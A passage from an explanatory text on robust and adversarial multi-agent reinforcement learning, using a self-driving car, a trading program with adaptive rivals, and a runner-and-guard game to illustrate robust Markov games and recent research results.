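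The finished car needs two kinds of test. One measures how safely and quickly it drives among ordinary drivers that were not part of its training. The other trains new adversaries against the car while its policy is held fixed, and counts only collisions that another policy could have avoided from the same starting position. A car that passes the second test by never merging would fail the first.

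### A trading program whose rivals adapt

Suppose a program has to buy a large block of shares every day. Buying in the morning normally costs 2 more than the opening price, and buying in the afternoon costs 4 more. A rival who guesses when the program will buy can buy first and sell to the program at a profit, which adds 6 to the program's cost.

| Program's extra cost | Rival waits in the morning | Rival waits in the afternoon |
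|---|---|---|
| Program buys in the morning | 8 | 2 |
| Program buys in the afternoon | 4 | 10 |

Buying every morning looks best in data from before the rival arrived, when it costs the program 2, but it costs 8 once the rival has learned the habit. A program that tosses a coin pays only 3 on average without the rival and never more than 6 with it. The rival profits by raising the program's cost, so a rival who cares only about money behaves like one who wants to do harm. A zero-sum Markov game is therefore a good model, once extended to give each side information the other cannot see.

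A robust MDP could give the wrong answer. If its uncertainty set lets the price at each time rise by 6 independently, the worst cost is 8 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, so the program always buys in the morning. This set leaves out the restriction that the rival must choose a time before seeing what the program does. An s-rectangular set can include that restriction, but then it is just another description of the rival. An SA-MDP would be no better, because a rival cannot falsify other people's orders.

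The program should train against a varied group of rivals that keep learning, and it must be able to randomise. Retraining it only against the latest rival could produce an endless chase like the one between the runner and the guard. To test the program, the designer can freeze it, train new rivals that may only place legal orders, and record how much they gain after watching it for a week, a month or a year. Replaying old market data is not enough because the recorded rivals cannot respond. The designer can treat several rivals as a single opponent, which is safe but pessimistic because it assumes they work together.

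### Robust Markov games

Traders also face changes in the market that no rival controls. A robust Markov game covers both dangers by giving the players an uncertain set of transition probabilities. In the zero-sum version, the opponent and the uncertain dynamics both work against player 1:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi_1(s)}\;\min_{\pi_2(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,o}\left[r(s,a,o)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a,o)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\right]$$

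Here $\mathcal U(s,a,o)$ is the set of possible transition probabilities after the players choose actions $a$ and $o$. The equation reduces to Shapley's equation when each set contains only one possibility, and to the equation for a robust MDP when player 2 has only one action.

The one-round runner's game shows why planning for one danger is not enough. Suppose the floor on the left may be slippery, so a runner who gets past the guard there still falls up to 20% of the time and earns nothing. Getting past the guard on the left is then worth only 0.8 in the worst case.

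| Runner's policy | What the runner planned for | Worst guard, dry floor | Worst guard, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Slippery floor, guard who tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Left with probability 0.333 | Dry floor, worst guard | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Left with probability 0.385 | Slippery floor, worst guard | 0.308 | 0.308 |

The runner who prepares for both dry and slippery floors loses 0.025 on the dry floor and gains 0.041 on the slippery one. Oddly, that runner goes left more often when the left is slippery. The guard has less reason to cover a slippery left side, so the runner has to go left more often to keep the guard from always covering the right.

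Small errors in a model can have much larger effects in general-sum games. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between a fisherman and law enforcement in two nearly identical cities, where one environment parameter is 0.049 in the first city and 0.051 in the second. Under the equilibrium learned in the first city, the fisherman loses the licence after 100 punishments, while under the one learned in the second, the fisherman is never punished. The equilibrium of the robust version is consistent across both cities. The researchers designed the example to make this point, so it shows that such jumps can happen, not that they are common. In a zero-sum game, a small change in the payoffs can abruptly change the best policy, but it can change the value only slightly.

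Adding uncertainty can also make a zero-sum game general-sum. The equation above assumes that the floor is always in the worst condition for the runner. If the guard also prepares for the worst, it assumes a dry floor. For the same run on the left, the runner then expects to gain 0.8 but the guard expects to lose 1, so their payoffs no longer sum to zero. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that finding an equilibrium in this kind of game is PPAD-hard, meaning it is as hard as finding one in a general-sum game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This is true even if the game lasts one round and only the rewards are uncertain.

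The problem becomes manageable for some common uncertainty sets, including those that limit the largest error in any reward. McMahan and colleagues also show that solving a robust Markov game is equivalent to solving an ordinary one with a suitable penalty on the players' policies. Designers often add such penalties just to stabilise training, and this result explains why they can also make a policy more robust.

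Learning also becomes harder with more players. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions, and many learning algorithms need data in proportion to that number. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives the first algorithms that avoid this growth in robust games with very large state spaces. With a simulator that can sample any situation, the amount of data in the paper's guarantee grows with the ninth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 512. The algorithm finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their actions.

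*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) proposes a method for two-player zero-sum games that learns the worst-case dynamics from ordinary play. In some training episodes, one player switches to an estimated best response, which provides data about situations the current pair of policies would not reach. Under several conditions, including good coverage of the relevant states, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. But this regret compares only the pair's joint result with the minimax value, so low regret does not guarantee that either policy is hard to exploit.

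In the main experiment, the method earned 0.239 when deployed, compared with 0.230 for a version that ignored uncertainty in the dynamics. A version trained without best responses earned more than either, at 0.288, but its estimated distance from equilibrium was about nine times that of the full method, although this figure varied widely between runs.
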